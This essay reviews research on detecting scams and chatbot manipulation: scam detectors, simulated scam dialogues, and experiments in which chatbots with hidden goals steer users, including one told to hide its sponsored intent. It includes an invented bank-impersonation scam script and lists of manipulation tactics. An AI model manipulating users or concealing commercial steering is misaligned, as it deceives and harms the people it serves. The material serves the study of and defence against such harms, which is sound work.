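A separate process follows the conversation. After the third message, an "investigator" prompt writes a summary, compares who the sender claims to be with who they seem to be, and sets a threat level. It runs again after five more messages if there is no threat, or after two if the threat is high, and updates the summary each time. A final prompt containing the summary, the most recent messages and the results of any contact checks is used to judge whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.

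Here is how the memory might develop in an invented chat:

| After message | Summary carried forward | Threat | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A stranger wrote by mistake. She is Anna, a nurse in Leeds. | None | Message 8 |
| 8 | Anna keeps chatting. She now says she trades currencies in Dubai. | High | Message 10 |
| 10 | Anna's job and city have changed. She offers to invest the user's savings today. | Scam warning | |

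By message 10, the input to a detector limited to the last six messages would no longer include the mention of the nurse in Leeds. It would still include the offer to invest, but not the change of identity that makes the offer more suspicious.

Adnan and colleagues compared this system with simpler ones that used the same model. The counts are of whole conversations:

| Method | Scams caught (of 128) | False alarms (of 150) |
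|---|---|---|
| Each message judged alone | 32 | 1 |
| Last 6 messages | 78 | 0 |
| Last 16 messages | 105 | 0 |
| Whole transcript, read once | 124 | 2 |
| Full system without the summary | 123 | 7 |
| Full system | 126 | 4 |

The full system's F1 for scams was 0.977. Judging messages separately missed three out of four scams, which is strong evidence that detecting these scams requires context. It is weaker evidence about authority or urgency cues, because the single-message part of the system focuses on links and contact details.

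The evidence for the summary is weaker than the comparison with the last six messages suggests. The six-message method made one decision, at the end of the conversation, whereas the full system made many and any alarm counted, so some of the full system's advantage comes from having more chances. Removing the summary from the full system is a better test, and the system then missed only three more scams and raised three more false alarms. Reading the whole transcript once was exactly as accurate overall as the full system, although it couldn't have warned anyone during the conversation.

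Adnan and colleagues also report a second method, which classified the conversation in a single call and raised ten false alarms instead of two. They describe the two methods in nearly identical terms, so the difference in false alarms may come from the prompt or from when the model had to decide. This difference is larger than the effect of removing the summary.

The summary matters more in long conversations. LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real romance scams, has a median of 469 messages per conversation after Adnan and colleagues cut everything that followed the successful scam. Their system flagged all 83, with the first alarm at message 9 on average. Without the summary, it flagged about 95%, and the average first alarm came at message 14. By their estimate, rereading the full history every three messages would take about 2.1 million tokens per conversation, compared with 94,000 for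 the summary method. In the short conversations of ConScamBench-278, the summary method used more tokens than rereading.

### What counted as an honest conversation

Of the 150 honest conversations, 135 came from datasets built for dialogue research. They include small talk, emotional support, travel bookings and bargaining exercises, which few people would mistake for a scam. Adnan and colleagues wrote the other 15 to resemble scams. Examples include a real fraud alert from a bank and a colleague's request for gift cards that the recipient verifies.

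They report a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, or four in 150 conversations. In their error analysis, they attribute all four to the 15 conversations written to look like scams. That would make the rate 27% for those 15 and zero for the other 135, so the overall rate depends mainly on how many easy conversations the benchmark contains.

A further test used 76 honest conversations that start the way scams do. The system wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%:

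| Honest conversation | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 2 of 10 |
| Family emergency | 1 of 9 |
| Money or cryptocurrency | 1 of 9 |
| Gift cards | 1 of 10 |
| Bank alerts, recruiters, marketplaces and customer support | 0 of 38 |

Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for everyday use, but their 95% confidence interval extends to 14.5%. They also wrote these conversations without links, phone numbers or email addresses, so the detector can't rely on contact details. But a genuine bank or recruiter would often provide some, and the system would then have to verify them.

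The perfect result on LoveFraud02 does not measure false alarms, because that collection has no honest conversations. The first alarm came by the sixth message in half of its chats, usually long before any request for money. The detector may have detected a real sign of fraud, such as an unlikely story about being an army doctor. It may also react to any friendly stranger, which would fit its false alarms on wrong-number conversations. Testing it on ordinary chats between people who have just met on a dating site would help decide between these explanations.

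People are not especially good at telling scams from honest conversations either. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 participants to judge 12 conversations, counting "not sure" as wrong. Participants identified scams 73.5% of the time but recognised honest conversations only 49.5% of the time. The system was given different tests, so these figures don't show how much better or worse it is than a person.

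### Scams retold to a bank

A bank that notices a suspicious payment may phone the customer about it. The customer then describes the scam, often without realising it is one. Ma and colleagues built EARS, a detector for these calls, using the scam reports on which they based their six groups of scams.

They removed business disputes, duplicates and very short reports, which left 102,054 reports. A topic model sorted these into 100 clusters, including one for the 36% of reports that fitted nowhere else. The researchers read the keywords and typical reports for the other 99 and merged those clusters into 18 "scenarios", such as fake job offers or threats from a supposed court. Annotators labelled 2,413 reports by hand, and a program copied the labels to reports with similar wording, giving 37,569 for training.

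During a call, EARS assigns each customer statement to one of three phases: unrelated talk, background or evidence of a scam. It does not flag a scam during the first two. Once evidence appears, it uses everything the customer has said so far to predict the scenario. The scammer's appeals to authority and urgency reach EARS second-hand, through the customer's account. In the example Ma and colleagues give, the customer says a power company threatened to cut him off unless he paid at once with gift cards.

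The test data consisted of 1,115 conversations. Ma and colleagues call them "real-world" in their abstract, but they explain later that an industry partner, Charm Security, generated them from real investigations because banks can't share recordings. The scores below are for single turns in conversations that the models had not trained on:

| Model | Correct group | Correct scenario | Scenario in top three | Scenario macro-F1 |
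|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, five labelled examples | 72.1% | 54.2% | 81.9% | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 82.1% | 71.4% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
| EARS, based on ELECTRA | 84.4% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4, which newer models have replaced, learned the scheme from five examples, while the trained models learned it from hundreds of conversations. Some of the categories differ only slightly. In nearly half of its errors, EARS picked the wrong category within the right group, for instance by confusing a fake job offer with unpaid work for a fake employer.

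Ma and colleagues conclude that knowledge from the scam reports transfers to the calls, but their results don't clearly show that. Ordinary pretrained models trained only on the calls had a scenario macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.66, and versions first trained on the reports started from almost the same scores. The later gains came from rewriting the training calls in different styles and from telling the model which phase the call had reached.

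EARS identified the right scenario 56–58% of the time when evidence first appeared, on average around the fourth turn. Waiting for one more answer raised its accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, and after six turns it reached 78–79%. A list of three likely scenarios may be enough for a staff member deciding what to ask next.

All the customers in these calls had encountered a scammer. A "legitimate" label from EARS means only that no evidence of a scam has appeared yet. The data therefore can't show how often EARS would flag a customer who had bought gift cards for a birthday.

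The bank's side of these calls could help test other detectors. In the printed example, the caller says he works in the bank's fraud department, mentions an unusual payment and asks for the customer's name and part of the account number. A scammer could open the same way, so a collection of genuine calls like this one would be a much harder test of false alarms than travel bookings.

### When a language model plays the victim

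Simulation also lets researchers vary the victim. Kumarage and colleagues (2025) gave simulated victims different personality traits to study who is more susceptible, as Lochstampfor and Roy describe. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, instead varied the models, pairing eight of them as scammer and victim in 18,648 dialogues. Each could last up to ten turns. The scammer model reported the outcome, and two people checked it:

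| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeds | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim identifies the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The dialogue breaks down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Most breakdowns happened because a model's safety rules stopped the role-play. The victim named the scam in 53% of the remaining Chinese dialogues and 41% of the remaining English ones.

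These figures aren't detection rates in the usual sense. They may be too low because a victim who asks for proof, stalls or insists on calling back may suspect a scam without saying so. Yuan and colleagues found that such responses were common, and many of the unresolved dialogues are probably cases of this kind. The figures may also be too high because the victim's prompt described a potentially suspicious situation, which gave the model a reason to be wary from the start. The test again included no honest dialogues, where that wariness could have been a mistake.

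Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because the models refused on the first turn to play a scammer. The researchers warn against treating the success rates as estimates of how well real scams work.

### Warning people during a call

A detector can correctly identify a scam and still fail to protect the victim, because the scammer can counter its warning. If the warning says that the caller is a fake prosecutor, for example, the scammer can produce forged court papers. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to address this by predicting what the scammer would say next. Someone who sees the prediction come true should have more reason to distrust the caller.

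They used 571 real Korean calls in which scammers had posed as prosecutors, divided into fragments, and added an equal number of honest examples in which a police officer summons someone for an investigation. Models had to classify each fragment and, if it was a scam, predict the scammer's next line and explain the purpose. Kim and colleagues report false alarms as a share of all test cases. Assuming that half of the cases were honest, as in the dataset as a whole, the share of honest cases wrongly flagged is twice as high:

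| Model | Accuracy | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 2% |
| EXAONE 2.4B, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 12% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.90 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, zero-shot | 0.70 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, zero-shot | 0.67 | 66% |

Police summonses are a good hard test case because an honest officer also uses authority and may set a date. But all the honest examples followed this one scenario, and the fine-tuned models were trained on it, so they might do much worse on a call from a real bank. The zero-shot models were not trained on it, and newer models have since replaced them.

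Kim and colleagues then tested the warnings on 90 people aged 20 to 59, in three groups of 30. Everyone listened to the same simulated 40-line scam call, with the text shown on a tablet. The researchers told them that the caller might be a scammer or a real prosecutor. One group got no warning, and another got a single warning when the caller asked about money. The third repeatedly saw predictions of the scammer's next line, along with the words "Warning!! This is a scam call", a police logo and an alert tone.

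After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer). The last column is the probability of differences at least this large between the groups if the warnings had no effect:

| Stage of the call | Predictions | Single warning | No warning | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a criminal case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 | 0.512 |
| Links the listener to it | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 | 0.159 |
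| Sets up a recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 | 0.346 |
| Asks about bank accounts | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 | 0.039 |
| Announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 | 0.024 |

Suspicion fell in every group while the caller set up the interview. This stage included instructions about recording, evidence and background noise, and their formality may have made the caller more believable. A request for money then raised suspicion even among people who had received no warning.

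The predictions clearly did better than no warning at the last two stages, although neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that the predictions also worked better than a single warning. The averages give little support for that at the stages that matter most, after the single warning appeared, when the two groups differed by only 0.27 and then 0.10 points on a seven-point scale. The gaps were larger earlier, when only one group had seen warnings, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

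The design also can't show whether the predictions themselves helped, because the people who saw them got more warnings too. No one heard an honest call, so the experiment can't show whether people got better at spotting scams or just became more distrustful of calls in general.

In a separate study by Adnan and colleagues, 45 people used the team's detector on a set of conversations, and 86.7% of the responses to its scam warnings were safe. When participants disagreed with a warning, the share of safe responses fell to 66.7%. In the team's study of 100 people without the detector, 83% chose to pause and verify when asked about a risky situation. The questions differed, so the small gap between 86.7% and 83% doesn't measure the detector's effect.

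Kim and colleagues have designed a phone app based on their approach. With the user's consent, it would transcribe the call, analyse it section by section and show a warning with the scammer's likely next line. During calls on speakerphone, it would run in the background and send notifications. The model would run on the phone to keep conversations private, which rules out the 10.8-billion-parameter version for now. EXAONE, the best phone-sized model in their tests, wrongly flagged about one honest case in eight and scored 0.53 out of 1 for predicting the next line, compared with 0.68 for the larger model. Participants in the experiment saw only predictions that the researchers had selected as accurate. An app would sometimes show a wrong one, which a scammer could use as proof that the warning was mistaken.

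## Manipulation by chatbots and what cue counts say about harm

A chatbot can also influence users, for instance when the company that runs it has instructed it to sell a subscription. Researchers often measure this by counting manipulative cues in its replies. The count describes how the chatbot behaves, but it indicates harm only if the cues also affect people.

### ChatbotManip

For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write whole conversations between a chatbot and a user. Each prompt gave a scenario, a list of possible outcomes, the outcome the chatbot should push for and one of seven manipulation tactics. In one scenario, an airport assistant called FamilyPass had to guilt-trip a family with young children into buying a paid fast pass. Others involved career decisions, past referendums or controversial opinions. For comparison, some prompts instead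 asked the chatbot only to be persuasive or only to be helpful. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the conversations. One model wrote both sides of each conversation, so the user's replies were generated from a prompt that already contained the tactic and the desired outcome.

The seven tactics come from the philosopher Robert Noggle:

- guilt-tripping
- peer pressure
- negging (making people feel bad about themselves, so that complying seems to put it right)
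- reciprocity pressure
- gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment)
- emotional blackmail
- fear enhancement

Peer pressure is the label closest to social proof, but it applies only if the chatbot suggests that refusing would make friends or peers think less of the user. "Most of our customers choose the annual plan" would probably not qualify. No label covers authority or urgency, so a chatbot that invented a deadline might be marked for fear enhancement or not marked at all.

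Seven annotators rated 553 conversations for each tactic and for manipulation in general. They found manipulation in 84% of the conversations whose prompts asked for it, 75% of those that asked only for persuasion and 10% of those that asked for help. Gaslighting was the most common tactic in the persuasion conversations, at 56%. That figure is hard to interpret, because a chatbot that firmly corrects a mistake also makes the user doubt their own judgment.

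Three annotators rated the same 100 conversations. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.61 for manipulation in general and, for specific tactics, ranged from 0.17 for negging to 0.59 for peer pressure. A tactic counted as present if its average rating was at least 4 on the seven-point scale. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, a tactic would have counted as present even when all three annotators neither agreed nor disagreed that it was there.

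Contro and colleagues then compared detectors. BERT can't take in a conversation of more than 700 tokens at once, so they used it to encode each sentence and trained a small recurrent network (a BiLSTM) to classify the sequence. They also gave large models the definitions zero-shot. These are F1 scores for whole conversations, averaged over five test splits:

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | BERT with BiLSTM, trained |
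|---|---|---|
| Manipulative in general | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Peer pressure | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Gaslighting | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Average of all eight labels | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On average, the small model nearly matches Gemini, the best of the large models tested, and it could run on a user's own device without sending private conversations elsewhere. But judging by the reported shares, about two-thirds of the annotations were positive for manipulation in general, so a program that always answered yes would score about 0.80 on that label, almost the same as the small model. The small model also tended to give a conversation every label or none, so it probably learned to recognize manipulation in general better than the separate tactics. Contro and colleagues consider neither model ready for real oversight, although newer models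 have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Chatbots against information cards

No real person took part in those conversations, so they can't show whether the tactics work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counted cues and also measured what happened to the people who received them. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

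Participants rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Explicit steering | A chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues |
| Non-explicit steering | A chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation |
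| Information cards | Six cards to flip over, selected to favour one side |

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. In the policy studies, a British participant might discuss whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health they compared two food supplements. Afterwards they could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up or stake some of their bonus. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

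Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare each chatbot with the cards. Among finance participants who had started out preferring the other fund, 35% of card readers switched to the promoted one, compared with 65% of those who talked to the explicitly steered chatbot. The odds of switching were 153 to 282 for the cards and 327 to 175 for the chatbot, so the odds ratio was 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. Each cell gives explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second:

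| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| View reversed | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The chatbot influenced people most in finance and least in health, where the non-explicit version strengthened views less often than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which appeared as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, while participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

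None of these ratios measures the effect of manipulation alone. People could ask the chatbot questions, which they couldn't do with a card, and some may have changed their minds because it gave them good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy". Comparing the two chatbots is more useful, because both had a hidden goal and could answer questions.

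### Whether more cues changed more minds

The researchers used a language model to label every chatbot reply in the policy studies for eight cues, including "false urgency or scarcity" and "social conformity pressure" but not authority. The model flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on some other group. When a language model replaced the human participant, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, so simulated conversations may greatly overstate how often real users would encounter these cues.

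The judge did well on clear examples labelled by experts, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94. It did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, where its accuracy against human labels was 0.57. When experts relabelled a few of these hard cases, their agreement (alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the lay annotators. Akbulut and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do, but 0.15 is only slightly better than chance. The counts are probably reliable for blatant cues and much less so for subtle ones.

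Explicit steering more than tripled the share of policy replies that contained a cue, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful.

That conclusion is fair, but the table also contains some evidence that the instructions to manipulate had an effect. Across the three subjects, explicit steering has the higher odds ratio in 11 of the 12 pairs and ties in the other. Three of the differences were significant, one for strengthened views in finance and two for strengthened and reversed views in health. The researchers validated and used the judge only on policy conversations, so it is unknown how many more cues the chatbots used under explicit steering in finance and health. The non-explicit prompt also banned deception, so cues may not have been the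 only difference.

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether users' beliefs or behaviour differed after conversations with a particular cue. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on another group and attempts to make users doubt the people or institutions around them were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. The analysis left out cues with 100 or fewer observations, and the significant results they describe don't include urgency or social conformity.

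These correlations don't show that fear backfires, because the chatbot may have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting. Mistakes by the judge would also make any real association look weaker. King (2026) writes in the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes. The study supports the narrower claim that some cues were associated with more change in belief. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

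*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 120 participants, in which authority-based cues made people most vulnerable and had the longest-lasting effects. Results on authority often conflicted across the phishing experiments, so one study of this size can't settle how well authority cues work when chatbots use them.

### Persuasion in nearly every reply

A cue count also means little unless we know how many cues an ordinary conversation contains. *Spontaneous Persuasion* looked for 40 techniques in everyday advice, using questions adapted from Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. In each conversation, one model answered a simulated user who replied in one of 15 styles, such as asking for facts, venting or arguing. Although the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 turns contained at least one technique.

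This result depends heavily on what counts as persuasion. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of turns and includes explaining step by step how nicotine patches work. "Framing" came second at 34.3%. The list also includes encouragement and asking people to reflect, so it would be hard to give a helpful answer that fits none of the labels. Telling someone who wants to stop smoking that millions of people have been in their position counts as social proof.

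The labelling method may have raised the total further. Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to label up to three techniques per turn. It could answer "none", but all three worked examples in the prompt contained at least one technique. On 53 replies that two experts also labelled, its precision was 58.3% when a technique counted as correct if either expert had marked it. About two in five of its labels were therefore wrong, even by this lenient standard.

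The same study labelled 372 popular human replies to the original Reddit posts and found a technique in 63.4% of them. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than the models did, and sometimes used time pressure, which was rare or absent in the models' replies. Urgency might therefore be more informative than most cues in a chatbot's advice, because ordinary answers seldom need it. This still needs to be tested on real conversations, including those where customer-service chatbots pass on real deadlines.

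When chatbots were instructed to persuade, they used logical appeals somewhat more often, but the share of turns with questions that encouraged users to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. The absence of such questions might be a more useful signal for a detector than the presence of logical appeals.

### Noticing a sales pitch

If people could recognise influence for themselves, it would matter less whether software could. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book to receive after the experiment. They used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The system randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. The last column gives the average accuracy with which participants identified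 these books:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Instructions to hide its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still much more effective than putting the sponsored books first, and fewer people noticed the persuasion.

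The accuracy column reflects both whether participants noticed bias and whether they could identify the sponsored books. After choosing, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those picks that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% noticed something and their picks were 80.1% correct, so the overall score of 17.9% is low mainly because most people noticed nothing. The low score with labels is also ambiguous because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, someone could read "Sponsored" and still not think of the chatbot's advice as biased.

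Trained readers found the chatbot's tactics much more easily. Salvi and colleagues had three recent models label every book description for 11 strategies and counted a strategy as present only if all three agreed. On 75 descriptions, this method had a macro-F1 of 0.90 against the labels on which two human annotators agreed. The models also received the catalogue entry for each book, so they could check claims about its ratings or genre, an advantage few detectors of scams or propaganda have.

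Social proof was 33 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books when the chatbot had open instructions to persuade, but it wasn't among the strategies that best predicted whether readers chose a sponsored book. The strongest predictor was adding caveats to rival books. Readers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when every rival got a caveat and no sponsored book did than when the chatbot treated both equally. Perfunctory descriptions of rivals came next, at 19 points, and tailoring the sponsored book to the reader's tastes was associated with a 12-point increase. The researchers didn't assign these strategies at random, so some of the association may come from the kinds of conversation in which the chatbot used them.

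A detector for authority, urgency and social proof would miss the two strongest predictors. For example, the chatbot might write three warm sentences about one thriller and only "It's a solid mystery" about another. The short sentence contains no cue, and its effect comes from the contrast with the longer description.

However, differences in the 11 strategies accounted for 57% of the gap between the openly persuasive chatbot and the one told to hide its intent. Cue counts can therefore track influence when researchers choose features suited to the task and compare how the chatbot treats each option.

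### Predicting who changes their mind

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether existing detectors could predict belief change. The 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, then rated the statement again. In some conditions GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments, and in others its hidden aim was meant to benefit the user.

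The researchers took prompts from earlier studies, including MentalManip, and had GPT-4o apply them to the full conversations. Eight of the nine resulting measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the shift in belief. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14. A detector's label of a conversation as manipulative was almost no help in predicting how far someone's belief moved.

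The target in this test was a little odd because it ignored direction. Someone who moved 20 points the other way because the chatbot annoyed them counted the same as someone it persuaded. Shen and colleagues present the results as a difference between tasks, not as proof that the detectors fail to find manipulative language.

They next asked four models to predict each person's final rating directly. The models received the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating. The last row below is a program that always predicts no change, whose average error equals the average size of the shift:

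| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Always "no change" | – | 15.7–15.8 |

The correlations show that the models had some ability to tell who moved and in which direction, but measured by error in points, only GPT-4o clearly beat the program that always predicted no change. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The detectors didn't receive that rating, and this time the direction of change counted, so comparing 0.46 with almost zero doesn't fairly measure how much better direct prediction works. Adding people's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all four.

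### Counting cues or measuring effects

Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their judgment. They call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", where a decision leaves someone worse off. On this view, a chatbot that invents a deadline has wronged even a user who sees through it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Counting attempts is also practical, because a developer can do it before releasing a model, without exposing the public to it. Experiments on effects need many participants and can't ethically cause serious losses.

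The moral argument is convincing about invented deadlines, but a cue count can be too high or too low even as a measure of process harm. The judge's definition of "false urgency" covers emphasising limited time whether or not the deadline is real, so it could include a chatbot urging someone to file a tax return due tomorrow. The flat descriptions in the book experiment would add nothing to the count, although they were part of a hidden attempt to steer people.

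Measuring effects is also difficult, because a change in belief may result from a good argument or leave nobody worse off. In the book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no significant differences. By that measure, steering did little damage. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by three points with the neutral chatbot, and hardly at all with the search page. Some people who had been content to keep their book evidently minded how they had come to choose it.

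For a developer, cue counts are most defensible as a record of how a chatbot behaved, provided that each cue's definition includes what makes it wrong and the judge can check for that. A false promise or an invented deadline meets this standard if the system has accurate information about what the company offers. The counts are much less suitable for ranking models by how dangerous they are. *CogManip* (2026) adds up an AI judge's scores for 15 strategies over 1,000 scenarios and treats higher totals as a sign of more severe manipulative tendencies. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. A model that manipulates more than the other models in a negotiation may well manipulate less than they do in another task.

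Some designers want to show users the counts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a chat interface that highlights manipulative language, explains the tactic and keeps a running total. The explanations could help people who, like most of the book buyers, would otherwise notice nothing. But the total might mislead them, since someone who sees a low number could reasonably think the chatbot has hardly influenced them.

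None of these experiments varied a single cue while holding the rest of the conversation constant. Researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, with the same goal and arguments, but add a false deadline to its replies for only one group. They could then compare how many people in each group chose an option that went against their previously stated preferences. Measuring belief after every turn would also show when the deadline took effect.

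## Why tactics that build up over a conversation are harder to detect

A deadline often works only because of what the speaker said before it. In the invented call below, a thief poses as an employee of the customer's bank. The third column shows what an annotator might mark after reading each of the thief's turns alone, and the last column shows what the same annotator might mark after reading the whole call up to that point.

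| Caller | Customer | Turn alone | With the earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Hello, it's Daniel from the card team at your bank. Is now a good time?" | Says yes | Authority | Authority |
| 2. "Did you spend £42 at a garden centre on Saturday?" | Says no | None | None |
| 3. "Could you open your banking app, so we're looking at the same thing?" | Opens it | None | Small commitment |
| 4. "Your case number is 4471. Could you read that back to me?" | Reads it back | None | Authority; small commitment |
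| 5. "After something like this we usually set up a fresh account. Shall I do that?" | Says yes | None | Authority; larger commitment |
| 6. "That's ready now. I'm here until five if you'd like to move things across today." | Starts a transfer | None, or mild urgency | Urgency |

A real bank could say any of these things, and a clerk who has just opened a savings account for someone might say the last one word for word. Read in order, though, they show a stranger getting a customer to send her money to an account he chose. "Today" sounds urgent only because turn 2 suggested that someone has copied her card, and she knows where to send the money only because she accepted his offer in turn 5. All of it depends on turn 1, for which the only evidence is Daniel's word. The case number sounds like the start of an official record, but it doesn't prove who he is.

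An annotator who labelled the finished call would mark authority, commitment and urgency and identify it as a scam, but the money would already be gone. A detector that classified each turn separately could warn in time, but it would have little evidence except a greeting, which every genuine bank call also contains, and a closing time. Annotators of parliamentary debates had a similar problem with straw men, which they could recognise only by remembering what the opponent had actually said.

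### Small requests before large ones

The requests in turns 3 and 4 are easy for the customer to grant. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, where someone gets agreement to a small request before making a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, phoned women at home in California and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked the same women to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received only the large request.

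Later research found a weaker effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found a correlation of only 0.17 between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked agreed to the large request, 58.5% of those who got the small request first would agree, compared with 41.5% of the rest. The opposite technique, "door in the face", starts with a request so large that most people refuse, followed by a smaller one. Its correlation was 0.15, and it worked only when the second request followed quickly. With foot in the door, the delay made no difference. A scammer could therefore get the small commitment in one conversation and make the large request in another, and a detector that analyzes each conversation separately would miss the connection.

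Both techniques also needed a prosocial topic, one that involves helping others. Protecting your own savings doesn't, so Daniel's small requests may change the customer's mind less than the table suggests. They still help him, because her banking app is now open and he has learned that she follows instructions.

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews the research and identifies several psychological processes that a first request may set off. One is self-perception. Someone who has just helped may come to see herself as a helpful person and so agree to the next request. Another is reactance, the urge to resist when you feel pushed, which may make her less likely to agree. The same series of requests could therefore persuade one person and make another resist.

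A series of small requests is weak evidence of manipulation, because IT helpdesks and opticians' receptionists checking appointments also ask people to open a program and read out a number.

### False alarms add up

Suppose a detector checks every turn and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If its mistakes are independent, the share of honest 30-turn conversations in which it raises at least one false alarm is

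1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

Suppose that 1% of conversations are scams and the detector catches every one. Among 10,000 conversations, it raises 100 correct alarms and about 4,500 false ones. Only about 2% of its alarms are correct, even though it is 98% accurate on honest turns.

The share of honest conversations flagged depends heavily on their length. The same detector would flag about 10% of those with five turns and 87% of those with 100. To flag only 2% of honest 30-turn conversations, it could wrongly flag no more than about one turn in 1,500.

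False alarms tend to cluster in the same conversations. Someone with a burst pipe, for example, will set off an urgency detector repeatedly, but only one conversation is wrongly flagged. With the same 2% error rate per turn, clustering reduces the share of honest conversations flagged, to 2% in the extreme case where all the false alarms fall in the same few conversations.

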